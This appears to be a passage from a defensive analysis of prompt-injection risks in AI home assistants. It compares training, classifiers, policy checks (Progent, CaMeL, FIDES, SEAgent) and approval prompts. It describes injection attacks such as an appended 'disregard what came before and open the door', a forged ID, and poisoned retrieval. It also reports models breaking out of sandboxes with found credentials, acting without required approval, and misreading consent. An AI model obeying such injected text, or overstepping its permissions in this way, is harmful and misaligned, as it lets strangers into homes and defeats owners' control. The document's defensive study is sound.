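Ji and colleagues tested SecAlign in a simulated smart home where the assistant could read messages and open the front door. The owner asked the assistant to read the messages that guests had recently left. The researchers added a guest's instruction to the end of this request, telling the assistant to disregard what came before and open the door. They report that this attack was still highly feasible but give no success rate.

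The result reflects the deployment more than the defence. SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions in the data part of its input, but here the guest's words were in the instruction part, so the model was not trained to ignore them. To test the training itself, the researchers needed to put the same words in a stored message and compare the success rates for the two positions. They also draw a conclusion about the application, which is that systems must isolate users' contexts from each other.

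Still, a household could not fix this just by setting SecAlign up properly, because SecAlign offers only two levels of authority and a guest needs one in between. If the application puts a guest's words in the data part, the model should ignore all the guest's requests, including the one for the hall lamp, which the owner allows. If it puts them in the instruction part, the guest gets the owner's powers.

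### Screening what goes in and what comes out

A classifier screens the model's input or output without changing the model. An input classifier scores how closely each incoming text resembles an attack, and the application withholds any text above a chosen threshold. An output classifier checks the model's reply or proposed tool call before the application acts on it.

PromptGuard is an input classifier that discards the whole of any email or document it flags, including data the agent needs. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test with Qwen3-4B, a small model, in which PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than a competing defence based on retraining. But the agent protected by PromptGuard finished the user's real task only 16.19% of the time. In a home, the owner might never hear a message about when their parents will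 arrive because someone planted an instruction at the end of it.

Screening also produces false alarms, which can outnumber the attacks it catches because attacks are rare. Suppose one message in a thousand contains an injection, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, it would flag 95 attacks and 999 harmless messages, so about nine flags in ten would be false. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through.

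Anthropic accepts a similar trade-off. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on safety tests, says that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses. Early tests of the next version, Fable 5.2, recorded about 55% fewer blocks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before. These classifiers look for dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology, so a request to open a door should not trigger them. When they do block something, an older model answers instead. A home system that copied this arrangement would have to prevent the older model from operating the lock too.

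Screening also depends on the application sending everything through the classifier, including voice transcripts, saved memories and summaries. Even then, it catches only attacks that look different from ordinary requests. A request to unlock the door at six can look the same whether it comes from the owner or an attacker, and an output classifier would receive an ordinary tool call. To judge the call, the classifier would need information about who was speaking and what the owner's table allows. With that information, ordinary code could make the decision without a classifier.

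Ji and colleagues review research in which attackers bypassed published defences, both trained models and classifiers, by adapting their text to each defence.

### Do more attacks make better training?

Developers now use models to generate attacks for training, since people cannot write enough of them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to find weaknesses before a wider release. The training used self-play, in which competing models improve against each other. OpenAI says its latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, meaning those tests can no longer measure much improvement.

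Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily protect it better. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions against three attacks that neither had seen. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on PISmith's collection, compared with 11 against the other version.

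A difference of eight tasks could partly be luck, and the researchers had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. But the larger collection also did worse in three of the team's four setups. Their explanation is that an attack tool keeps rewording a trick once it works. Both tools' variety checks measure wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its own by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The model may therefore be trained on thousands of versions of a few tricks.

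The team's own system, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding new ones. It then trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. In effect, the agent learns to estimate T_q, the minimal set of actions the request needs. This suits a household better than training that leads an agent to abandon the task whenever something looks suspicious. The retrained Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original model.

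On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against agents trained this way. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. An outside sender may well have 250 tries, since a message costs almost nothing to send.

### How well the newest models resist

The most detailed comparison of frontier models, the most capable available, comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The benchmark consists of 1,130 indirect prompt injection attacks across 28 scenarios involving coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Anthropic developed it with the testing company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on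 the previous version. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts, as reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
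| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. Anthropic helped build the test and published the scores, so independent results deserve more weight. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened in late 2026, provides some. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted injection best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models did nearly as well. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that a household could run on its own hardware, the rate was 94.3%.

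Opus 5's July score of 2.0% would have put it ahead of both Gemini models, so the two tests probably differ in their attacks or settings. Results from different laboratories are even harder to compare. VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results from Gray Swan's attacks and an internal browser test, while OpenAI used an internal test of connected services. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for that model as 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect. The indirect figure implies a failure rate of 2.87%, which cannot fairly be ranked against rates that allow 15 attempts.

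Test conditions can change a single model's result by a factor of nine. In a three-week public contest run by Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, some of which involved smart-home controllers. Attackers had the lowest success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and the highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. But when Gray Swan used what it considered very strong attacks, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The contest also counted an attack only if the agent hid the harmful action from the user, so it would exclude a case where an agent unlocked a door for a burglar and told the user.

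In the same report, attackers given ten attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 33.6% of the time, and those given a hundred succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, these rates would have been 38% and 99%, so here too some cases were much harder to break than others.

Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder reports, but this doesn't prove that it would resist every attack in use. If the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent would meet, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. But they are not a random sample, and attackers will look for scenarios that the testers missed. Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that tests with predefined attacks create a false sense of security for this reason.

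Several models are newer than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November. Gray Swan lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol under 17 November and Gemini 4 Neon under 18 November. Gray Swan's tests of these three models include single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its refusals. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%.

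Those rates combine single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so they do not isolate the effect of a longer conversation. However, iAfrica reports that the safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. The rates are also a poor guide to what a persistent teenager could achieve because the requests tested, like those in the cold-start study, would be unacceptable from anyone.

Agents can also exceed their permissions without any attacker, though Anthropic reports that its models now do this much less often. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs), and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A similar case at home would be an assistant that cannot change the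 heating with its own access, so it uses the owner's administrator password, which it found in a note. However, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### What 1% means for a lamp and for a lock

Imperfect resistance is still valuable. Reducing an attacker's success rate from 20% to 2% prevents nine in ten of the wrong actions the attacker would have caused. The attacker also has to try more often to succeed, which gives the owner more chances to notice. In a case like the fake delivery page, where the owner has already authorised the unlocking, the model's judgement may be the last defence.

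Whether a given rate is low enough depends on the device. Suppose that outsiders make 50 attempts a year on each device, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of wrong actions is

50 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year,

or one every two years for each device. An owner might put up with a lamp that switches wrongly once a month, but want the front door to open for a stranger no more than once in a century. Dividing the tolerated number of wrong actions a year by the number of attempts gives the highest acceptable success rate.

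| | Lamp | Front-door lock |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated wrong actions a year | 12 | 0.01 |
| Highest acceptable success rate | 24% | 0.02% |
| Expected wrong actions a year at 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rate of 1% is 24 times lower than the lamp requires but 50 times too high for the lock. Even the 0.2% that Opus 5 achieved on a single attempt is ten times too high for the lock. Owners will disagree about the tolerances, but accepting 1% for the lock means accepting that a stranger will open the door every other year at this rate of attack.

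A burglar can also spread the attempts over many houses. If the burglar sends a message to 200 houses and each has an independent 1% chance of opening its door, the expected number of open doors is two, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The same campaign against lamps would switch about two of them.

However, houses that use the same assistant are unlikely to fail independently. A message that works in one may work in most of them, so the burglar would usually get into none of the houses and occasionally into most of them. Using different models in different houses would only partly prevent this, since Zou reports that 15% to 50% of the attacks in Gray Swan's contests also worked on other models. The developer could retrain the shared model to resist the message in every house at once, but only after somebody had noticed the attack.

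## Where should permission be checked, and what should the rules say?

A burglar who finds the right wording may get past every copy of a model, but wording has no effect on code that rejects any request from an outside sender to open the front door. Engineers call such code a policy check. It runs outside the model and allows each tool call, denies it or refers it to the user. The rules are then the hard part to write, because code can compare a call with a list of permitted calls, but some honest requests produce exactly the same call as dishonest ones.

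### Between the model and the device

The owner could put her table of permissions in the model's instructions, in the lock, or in a check on the tool calls that pass between them. If the table is in the instructions, the model weighs it against everything else in its context. A check in the lock would come too late, because the lock receives only a command, with no record of who asked or what the assistant had read. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reasons to check tool calls: an agent affects the outside world only through them, and each call has a name and typed arguments that code can compare with a rule. This check always gives the same result for the same call under the same rules.

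Microsoft's developer post *Information-flow control* recommends, as a rule of thumb, that designers assume a model's mistake or an injected instruction can cause anything the agent is able to do for its user. So if the assistant must never open the door for a guest, the software has to make that impossible when a guest is asking.

The check covers only the calls that pass through it. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its tool servers, but it then misses any tool built into the agent. Scheduled tasks create a similar gap at home. If the assistant sets up an automation that unlocks the door at six, the check runs when the assistant creates the automation but not when the door unlocks. A rule about the door must therefore also cover any call that schedules an unlocking.

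### A short list of tools

In the simplest design, software chooses which tools to offer the model before it starts work. The software can choose by speaker, for example by offering only the lamp and thermostat tools when the request comes from a guest. It can also choose by task, using a model to read the user's request and remove every tool the task doesn't need.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested selection by task on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. This simple filter reduced the number of planted attacks the agent carried out from 152, with no protection, to 20.

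A list can only allow or block whole tools. Shi and colleagues found that filtering either removes a tool that the task needs or leaves it available with any arguments. A list therefore can't express several cells in the owner's table. The teenager may set the thermostat only within a range and unlock the door only to let themselves in. A list is still a good first layer for the guest, who has few permissions, and it is easy to set up correctly.

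### Rules on names and arguments

Progent replaces the list with rules. Each one allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet some condition. The teenager's thermostat rule might be:

allow set_thermostat when 17 ≤ temperature ≤ 21.

When the model proposes a call, Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks those that forbid calls before those that allow them. If no rule applies, it blocks the call and returns a short explanation to the agent, which can then continue with the rest of the task.

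Nobody could write rules in advance for every request a user might make, so a model writes them from the user's request before it has read anything else. If the owner asks for the day's messages, the first set of rules would allow only the tool that reads messages. The model may propose changes as results arrive, and this is where an attacker could interfere. Let A(P) be the set of calls that a set of rules P allows. Progent applies a proposed set P′ automatically only if

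A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, if the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not. A solver, a program that proves or refutes logical statements, makes this comparison. Any other change needs approval. Suppose the outside sender's message about opening the door at six fools the model into proposing a rule that allows the unlocking. The solver classifies the proposal as an expansion, and the door stays shut unless somebody approves it.

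Shi and colleagues report that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Users' ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with Progent as without it. In these tests, the researchers approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and each expansion, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to 0%, and only 6% of updates were expansions.

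Progent also reduced the attack success rate on a model already trained with SecAlign from 4.8% to 0.3%. Training and rules evidently stop different attacks, which is a reason to use both.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) criticizes Progent because people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and because hostile tool results might lead an update to loosen those rules. The second criticism holds when the software approves expansions automatically. Otherwise the solver refers the loosening to the user for approval, which is safer only if the user makes the right decision.

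The owner's table would go into what Shi and colleagues call generic policies, which stay fixed and take priority over the rules for a particular task. Shi and colleagues state that the combined rules can never allow more than the generic ones, but their algorithm doesn't guarantee this. If the generic rules neither allow nor forbid a call, the algorithm applies the task's rules, which may allow it. The owner would therefore have to write each "No" in the table as an explicit rule that forbids the action.

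Progent's conditions also refer only to the arguments of the tool call. They can limit the temperature, but they can't depend on who is speaking or whether the teenager is at home. The surrounding software would have to identify who is speaking and load that person's rules. Progent assumes that the user means well, which is reasonable for a private email agent but not for a smart speaker in a kitchen.

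### A plan made before the untrusted text arrives

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. *CaMeLoT*, a 2026 paper that builds on CaMeL, describes the steps. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. If the plan needs a fact from a message, a second, quarantined model with no tools extracts it, and the interpreter stores the answer as a variable.

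Suppose the owner asks the assistant to read out her messages and then switch on the hall lamp. The plan has those two steps and is complete before any software opens a message. The outside sender's sentence about the door can reach the quarantined model, but it can't add a third step to the plan.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's prompt injections, while tasks succeed about as often as without it. Shi and colleagues, whose own system is a rival, write that CaMeL does affect usefulness and that developers have to change the agent's architecture to adopt it. But they don't have to change the model, which CaMeL treats as a black box (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025), so it would suit a household whose model runs on somebody else's servers.

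A fixed plan doesn't work for requests whose steps can't be known in advance. If the owner says "do whatever my sister asks in her message", the steps depend on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read. Even when the steps can be planned, the plan doesn't set all the values used in them in advance. The quarantined model can still extract a false name or number, and the plan will pass it to the right tool.

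CaMeL's interpreter tags every variable with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". Whether a false value gets through therefore depends on the rules written for that tool.

### Labels that restrict later actions

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is designed around such labels. It gives every piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces of data gets the most restrictive combination of their labels, so a summary of nine trusted messages and one untrusted message is untrusted.

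Like CaMeL, FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the planning model's context, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains. It differs in letting the model plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, ask a quarantined model about the contents, or open the variable. Opening it makes the whole conversation untrusted, which restricts what the agent may do from then on. The strictest rule for a consequential call, such as unlocking a door, is

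ℓ(tool) ⊔ ℓ(argument₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argumentₙ) = trusted,

where ℓ gives the label and ⊔ combines labels cautiously. In words, the choice of tool and every argument must come from trusted sources.

Confidentiality labels would help with the indoor camera. If a picture has the label {owner}, the software can refuse to send it to any channel that other people can read. When a reply draws on two labeled messages, only people named on both labels may read it. For example, if the owner and the teenager may read one message, and the owner and her sister may read the other, only the owner may read the reply.

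Costa and colleagues also describe an integrity label that lists everyone who could have contributed to a piece of data, although they test only the two-level version. A household could use this richer label with the permissions R from the earlier definition of a confused deputy, and allow a call only if

(w, target) ∈ R for every contributor w.

This rule covers people who influence a request without passing it on, which intersecting permissions along a chain of agents does not. It would have stopped the fake delivery page from getting the door opened, because whoever wrote the page has no right to open it. But it would also stop the real delivery page, and after any message from outside it would block control of even the lamp.

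FIDES can relax the strict rule safely by limiting the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. A one-word answer from a list has no room for an injected instruction, so the rules can let it influence a consequential action. A recipe could set the oven in this way if the software accepts only a number between, say, 150 and 220 °C. But a short answer can still cause harm. For example, a burglar could get in by tricking the model into answering "yes" when asked whether the courier has arrived.

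The table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The last column is the average of the benchmark's four settings.

| Agent | Successful injections | User tasks completed, with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

Labels and checks stopped every attack, but the better of the two protected agents completed only half of the users' tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16. Some of the loss is deliberate, and no model will recover it, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

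The zero also needs some qualification, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This tests the mechanism cleanly, but a household has no such list of where attacks will appear.

Microsoft now ships FIDES with Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Using it in a home would still take work because, according to Microsoft's post, each tool on an existing server needs a description of its output, a function that assigns labels, and a rule.

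### SEAgent's rule in plain words

SEAgent stores old messages with their sources and has rules about which steps may follow others. A rule can forbid information from flowing along a certain path in SEAgent's graph, such as from the message tool to the assistant and then to the lock. The rules use labels on each tool, which record what it acts on (local, external or physical), whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is private and trustworthy.

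Ji and colleagues wrote this rule against indirect prompt injection:

deny tool A → … → tool B if A is external and unfiltered, B writes or executes, and B's sensitivity is moderate or high.

Once the assistant has read unverified text from an outside service, it may not use a tool that changes something if a mistake could do more than trivial harm. The next table applies this rule to the house after the assistant has read an outside message. The door's labels come from Ji and colleagues, and the other labels follow their criteria.

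| Action | Type | Sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a lamp | Execute | Low | Allowed |
| Set the thermostat | Execute | Moderate | Denied |
| Fetch a picture from the indoor camera | Read | High | Allowed |
| Start the oven | Execute | High | Denied |
| Unlock the front door | Execute | High | Denied |
| Silence the smoke alarm | Execute | High | Denied |

Most of this is what the owner would want. The lamp still works, which it didn't under the rule about contributors, and the message can't open the door. But the assistant can still fetch a picture from the camera, because that only reads data. A second rule stops the assistant from emailing highly sensitive personal data, but it applies only to the email tool, so the owner would need another rule to stop the assistant from sending the picture through a different messaging service.

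The rule also has a gap at the other end of the path, because it applies only when the text comes from an external service. Ji and colleagues label a smart lock's access history as physical and unfiltered, so its output might contain something malicious that the rule wouldn't catch. A note held up to the doorbell camera would presumably count as physical too, so the rule wouldn't match if the assistant read the note and then opened the door. The household could delete the word "external" from the rule, but that would cause more false alarms.

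### Admitting the daughter

The hardest request for all of these systems sounds ordinary. The owner asks the assistant to give her adult daughter, who lives elsewhere, access to the front door, and adds that her daughter's ID is in a recent message. The assistant has to read a message from outside and let it determine how it acts on the lock.

Ji and colleagues tested an assistant running CaMeL against an attacker who substituted a different ID in the message. The privileged model planned the right steps and CaMeL protected that plan, but the quarantined model extracted the attacker's ID and the interpreter passed it to the lock, which opened for the wrong person.

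It's less clear that this is a failure of CaMeL's design. As *CaMeLoT* explains, a policy function receives the source of each argument, so a rule could have denied an ID that came from a message. Ji and colleagues don't describe which policy, if any, they set for the tool that grants access. The case shows that a fixed plan alone is not enough. CaMeL's designers evidently thought so too, since they added the tags.

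Progent could also fail when it narrows a rule. Suppose its first set of rules lets the assistant grant access to any ID, because nobody knows the daughter's ID yet. After the message arrives, the model proposes restricting the rule to the ID in the message. Progent applies this change without asking anyone, because it narrows the rule. If the ID is the attacker's, the assistant may now grant access only to the attacker. Shi and colleagues don't test this case, but they say Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs.

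A strict provenance rule makes the opposite error and keeps out the daughter as well as the attacker. SEAgent's rule denies the call because there is a path from an external, unfiltered message to a highly sensitive tool. FIDES's strictest rule denies it because one argument is untrusted. Ji and colleagues don't report running SEAgent on this request, but the outcome follows from the published rule and labels.

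The call for the daughter's real ID and the call for a false one have the same history, so no rule about history can separate them. The software needs an independent fact, which the owner can supply by enrolling people in advance through her own app, with an ID for each. Let E be the set of enrolled pairs, such as (daughter, 4471) and (cleaner, 2080). A simple rule would accept any ID that appears in E. This is the fixed-list idea from FIDES, and it limits an attacker to the few enrolled IDs.

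The attacker could still substitute the cleaner's ID for the daughter's. A better rule uses the part of the request that is already trustworthy, which is the owner's word "daughter":

allow grant_access(x) if (daughter, x) ∈ E.

| Rule for the ID | Daughter's real ID | Stranger's ID | Cleaner's ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan with no rule about sources | Admits her | Admits the stranger | Admits the cleaner |
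| Strict provenance rule | Denies | Denies | Denies |
| Any enrolled ID | Admits her | Denies | Admits the cleaner |
| The ID enrolled for "daughter" | Admits her | Denies | Denies |

Under the last rule, the software could take the ID from the list without opening the message. None of these studies tests an enrolment list, but its behaviour is easy to predict because it is ordinary code. The list doesn't help people the owner hasn't enrolled, and if the daughter's ID changes, she has to wait outside until her mother updates it.

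Attackers can also target the list. A message saying that the daughter has a new phone and a new ID is as easy to write as the original forgery. If the assistant can edit the list, such a message could persuade it to add the attacker's ID, so the assistant should not control enrolment.

### What SEAgent's zero means

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the attacker plants instructions in tool results. They added a version that puts the instructions in a database, which the software searches for relevant passages before the model answers. Some of the attacks aim at physical harm, such as unlocking a door. The table shows how often those attacks succeeded.

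| Where the instruction was | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | 21.76% | 0% |
| Poisoned retrieval | 80.00% | 0% |

The unprotected model resisted most instructions in tool results but followed four in five of those in retrieved passages. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps each tool in its own compartment, stopped all the physical-harm attacks in tool results. But separating the tools did little good once the central planner had read the attacker's text in retrieved passages, and 54.55% of those attacks succeeded.

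SEAgent's zeros are credible, but they follow closely from the labels. If somebody has labeled the source unfiltered and the lock highly sensitive, the rule must deny the call, however persuasive the text. The experiment confirms that the software applies its rules correctly to realistic attacks, but it gives less information about a house where some labels are wrong.

A model proposed the labels for the benchmark's 80 tools, and human reviewers checked them, replacing the model's label wherever they disagreed. Agreement was high overall, with a Cohen's κ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was lowest, at 0.77, for sensitivity, a label the rules rely on heavily. The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low in sensitivity, but the reviewers rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. In a home, a single mistake like this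 about the oven would exempt it from the rule altogether.

SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, whereas Progent blocks it. Allowing by default keeps an assistant useful when its owner buys a new device, but it also lets through any harmful action that the rules fail to cover. A household could reasonably allow unmatched calls to lamps and block unmatched calls to ovens and anything at least as dangerous.

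SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both in tasks with three or more tools, where the false alarm rate was 5.13%. In both cases, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before recording health data or making an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent such false alarms. It would, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, the label would also let an edited page reach the tools that the rule protects.

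The false alarm rates also come from a different benchmark, API-Bank, where evidently few tasks require the agent to read outside text and then do something sensitive. In Costa and colleagues' study, the ordinary agent with labels and policy checks worked under a similar restriction, and its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. A home assistant that regularly reads messages and controls household devices would probably produce more false alarms than the API-Bank figures suggest.

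Ji and colleagues did not test SEAgent against direct injection by a malicious user, because they rely on separate user contexts to prevent it. SEAgent's published rule language can name agents, tools and databases but not users, so it can't express the owner's table directly. The software would need a different set of rules for each person.

### One permission for the whole lock

Rules can only be as precise as the permissions they refer to. In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, Fernandes, Jung and Prakash (2016) examined this problem by analysing the source code of 499 apps for SmartThings, Samsung's platform for home devices. Their study came years before language models controlled any of these devices.

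SmartThings apps requested capabilities, each of which bundled several commands. The lock capability included both "lock" and "unlock", so an app that only locked the door at night could also unlock it. Fernandes and colleagues found that 55% of the apps did not use all the rights their capabilities included. When an owner chose a device for an app, the platform also gave the app every other capability the device had. Because a lock also reports its battery level, an owner who let an app monitor the lock's battery also let it control the lock. As a result, 42% of the apps received capabilities they had neither requested nor used.

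The researchers demonstrated the danger with an app disguised as a battery monitor that requested only the battery monitoring capability. It captured a door lock's PIN codes as the owner programmed them and sent them by text message. In many cases the excess permissions weren't the developers' fault, since the platform offered nothing narrower.

An assistant's tools can have the same problem. A single tool that schedules actions on any device has to have one sensitivity label for both the lamp and the oven. Ji and colleagues label such a tool for Google Home as highly sensitive. That is the safe choice, but once the assistant has read a message, the label also prevents the owner from scheduling a lamp.

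People don't think about access in terms of whole devices either. Participants in a study by He and colleagues gave very different answers about playing music and ordering goods through the same voice assistant. Fernandes and colleagues cite research by Ur and colleagues on products that included Philips Hue lights and a Kwikset door lock. Each product had its own access controls, which did not support sharing with children or temporary workers. Both findings are reasons to write rules about particular actions by particular people, although neither study measured how many such rules a household would be willing to maintain.

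One way to limit the number of permissions is to split one only when the actions it covers differ in the harm they could do. Fernandes and colleagues suggest designing capabilities around risk. A single permission can cover turning the lamp on and off. Starting and stopping the oven should be separate permissions, so that a guest who smells burning can have the assistant switch it off without the owner's approval.

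### A rule about the state of the house

Even precise permissions fail when permitted actions add up to something harmful. The teenager broke none of the owner's rules by coming home, unlocking the front door, having the lamps and heating turned down, and leaving through the back, but together these actions left the house dark, empty and unlocked.

Costa and colleagues mention that a policy could also examine the sequence of actions an agent has taken. A record of the assistant's actions would miss a door that somebody had unlocked with a phone app, though. SEAgent's graph would normally miss the sequence even if the assistant had done everything, because the software clears the graph after each request and the teenager's requests came ten minutes apart. The current state of the devices is a better guide. Let s′ be the state that the house would be in after a proposed call. The rule could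 be:

deny a call to a lamp or the heating if, in s′, every lamp is off, the heating is at its away setting and the front door is unlocked.

At six, the teenager asks the assistant to unlock the door. The rule restricts only lamp and heating requests, so it doesn't apply. Ten minutes later, the assistant switches off the last lamp, which the rule allows because the heating is still on. The teenager then asks for the away setting. This would meet all three of the rule's conditions, so the check denies the call and returns the reason. The teenager has the assistant lock the door, asks again and gets the setting. If the teenager had asked for the away setting before asking for the lamps to be switched off, the rule would have kept the last lamp on instead.

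The rule leaves out calls to the lock because a version that covered every call would deny the unlocking whenever the house was already dark and on its away setting, which would shut out a teenager coming home to an empty house in winter. As a result, the rule misses the same combination when the unlocking comes last. To catch that, the software would need to detect whether anyone had come in.

It would also flag a violation when the owner goes to bed with the door unlocked, which she would probably welcome. The check doesn't run if the teenager switches off the last lamp at the wall, because that involves no tool call.

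The rule also depends on device reports being genuine. In another of Fernandes and colleagues' demonstrations, an app with no permission to control the alarm forged a device's report, and a legitimate app responded by raising a false fire alarm. Someone who could forge a report that the front door was locked would defeat the rule without compromising the assistant, so the check should read the lock's state directly from the lock and not rely on reports from any other program.

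## When does a user's "yes" count as permission?

A policy check can also refer a tool call to the user for approval. In the owner's table, the overnight guest may start the oven or have the front door unlocked only if the owner approves each time. Progent's wider rules and Google's confirmations for device control also depend on a person's answer. All three rely on a "yes" meaning that somebody with authority over the device has agreed to what it is about to do.

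A user's "yes" counts as permission only if that user has the right to approve the action. Code that the model can't alter must show the user the exact device, the action and how long its effect will last. The approval must cover only that one action and expire soon if unused.

### What the software has to record

Suppose the guest returns at ten to six while the owner is at work, and asks the assistant to open the front door. The assistant proposes a call c, which would unlock the door for two minutes. The policy check holds the call and sends a question to the owner's phone, built from c itself, that names the door, the two minutes and the speaker where the request came from. If she agrees, the software stores her identity u, the call c* that she saw, and an expiry time e one minute later. At time t, the check releases c only if

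u ∈ A(c), c = c*, and t ≤ e,

where A(c) is the set of people who may approve c, and only if no earlier call has used the approval. The two minutes limit how long the door stays unlocked. The one minute limits how long the assistant can wait before unlocking it.

Without the condition on u, the hall speaker could ask the guest "Are you sure?" and accept the guest's answer. That question catches misheard commands but not unauthorised ones. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for device makers, describes both a yes-or-no question and a PIN, and advises against the yes-or-no question for security devices.

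A vague question makes the comparison with c* useless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so a user who approved a routine-looking setup script also approved whatever code was inside it. A household would have the same problem if an agent asked whether to run the "Evening" scene and somebody had added a command to unlock a door to that scene. The question should list what each device will do.

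If the model writes the permission question, a model that has followed planted text could describe unlocking the door as testing the lock. Code must also decide whether to ask. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). With a permission set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking and later said it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. A draft does little harm, but an agent that made the same inference about a lock could let someone in.

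SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini could count a user's "yes" to one question as consent to another. SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025, Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that classifier improvements had mitigated it, and SafeBreach published its findings on 3 June 2026. A classifier can make this confusion rarer, but comparing c with c* prevents it, provided the owner saw c*, because an answer about anything else doesn't authorise the call.

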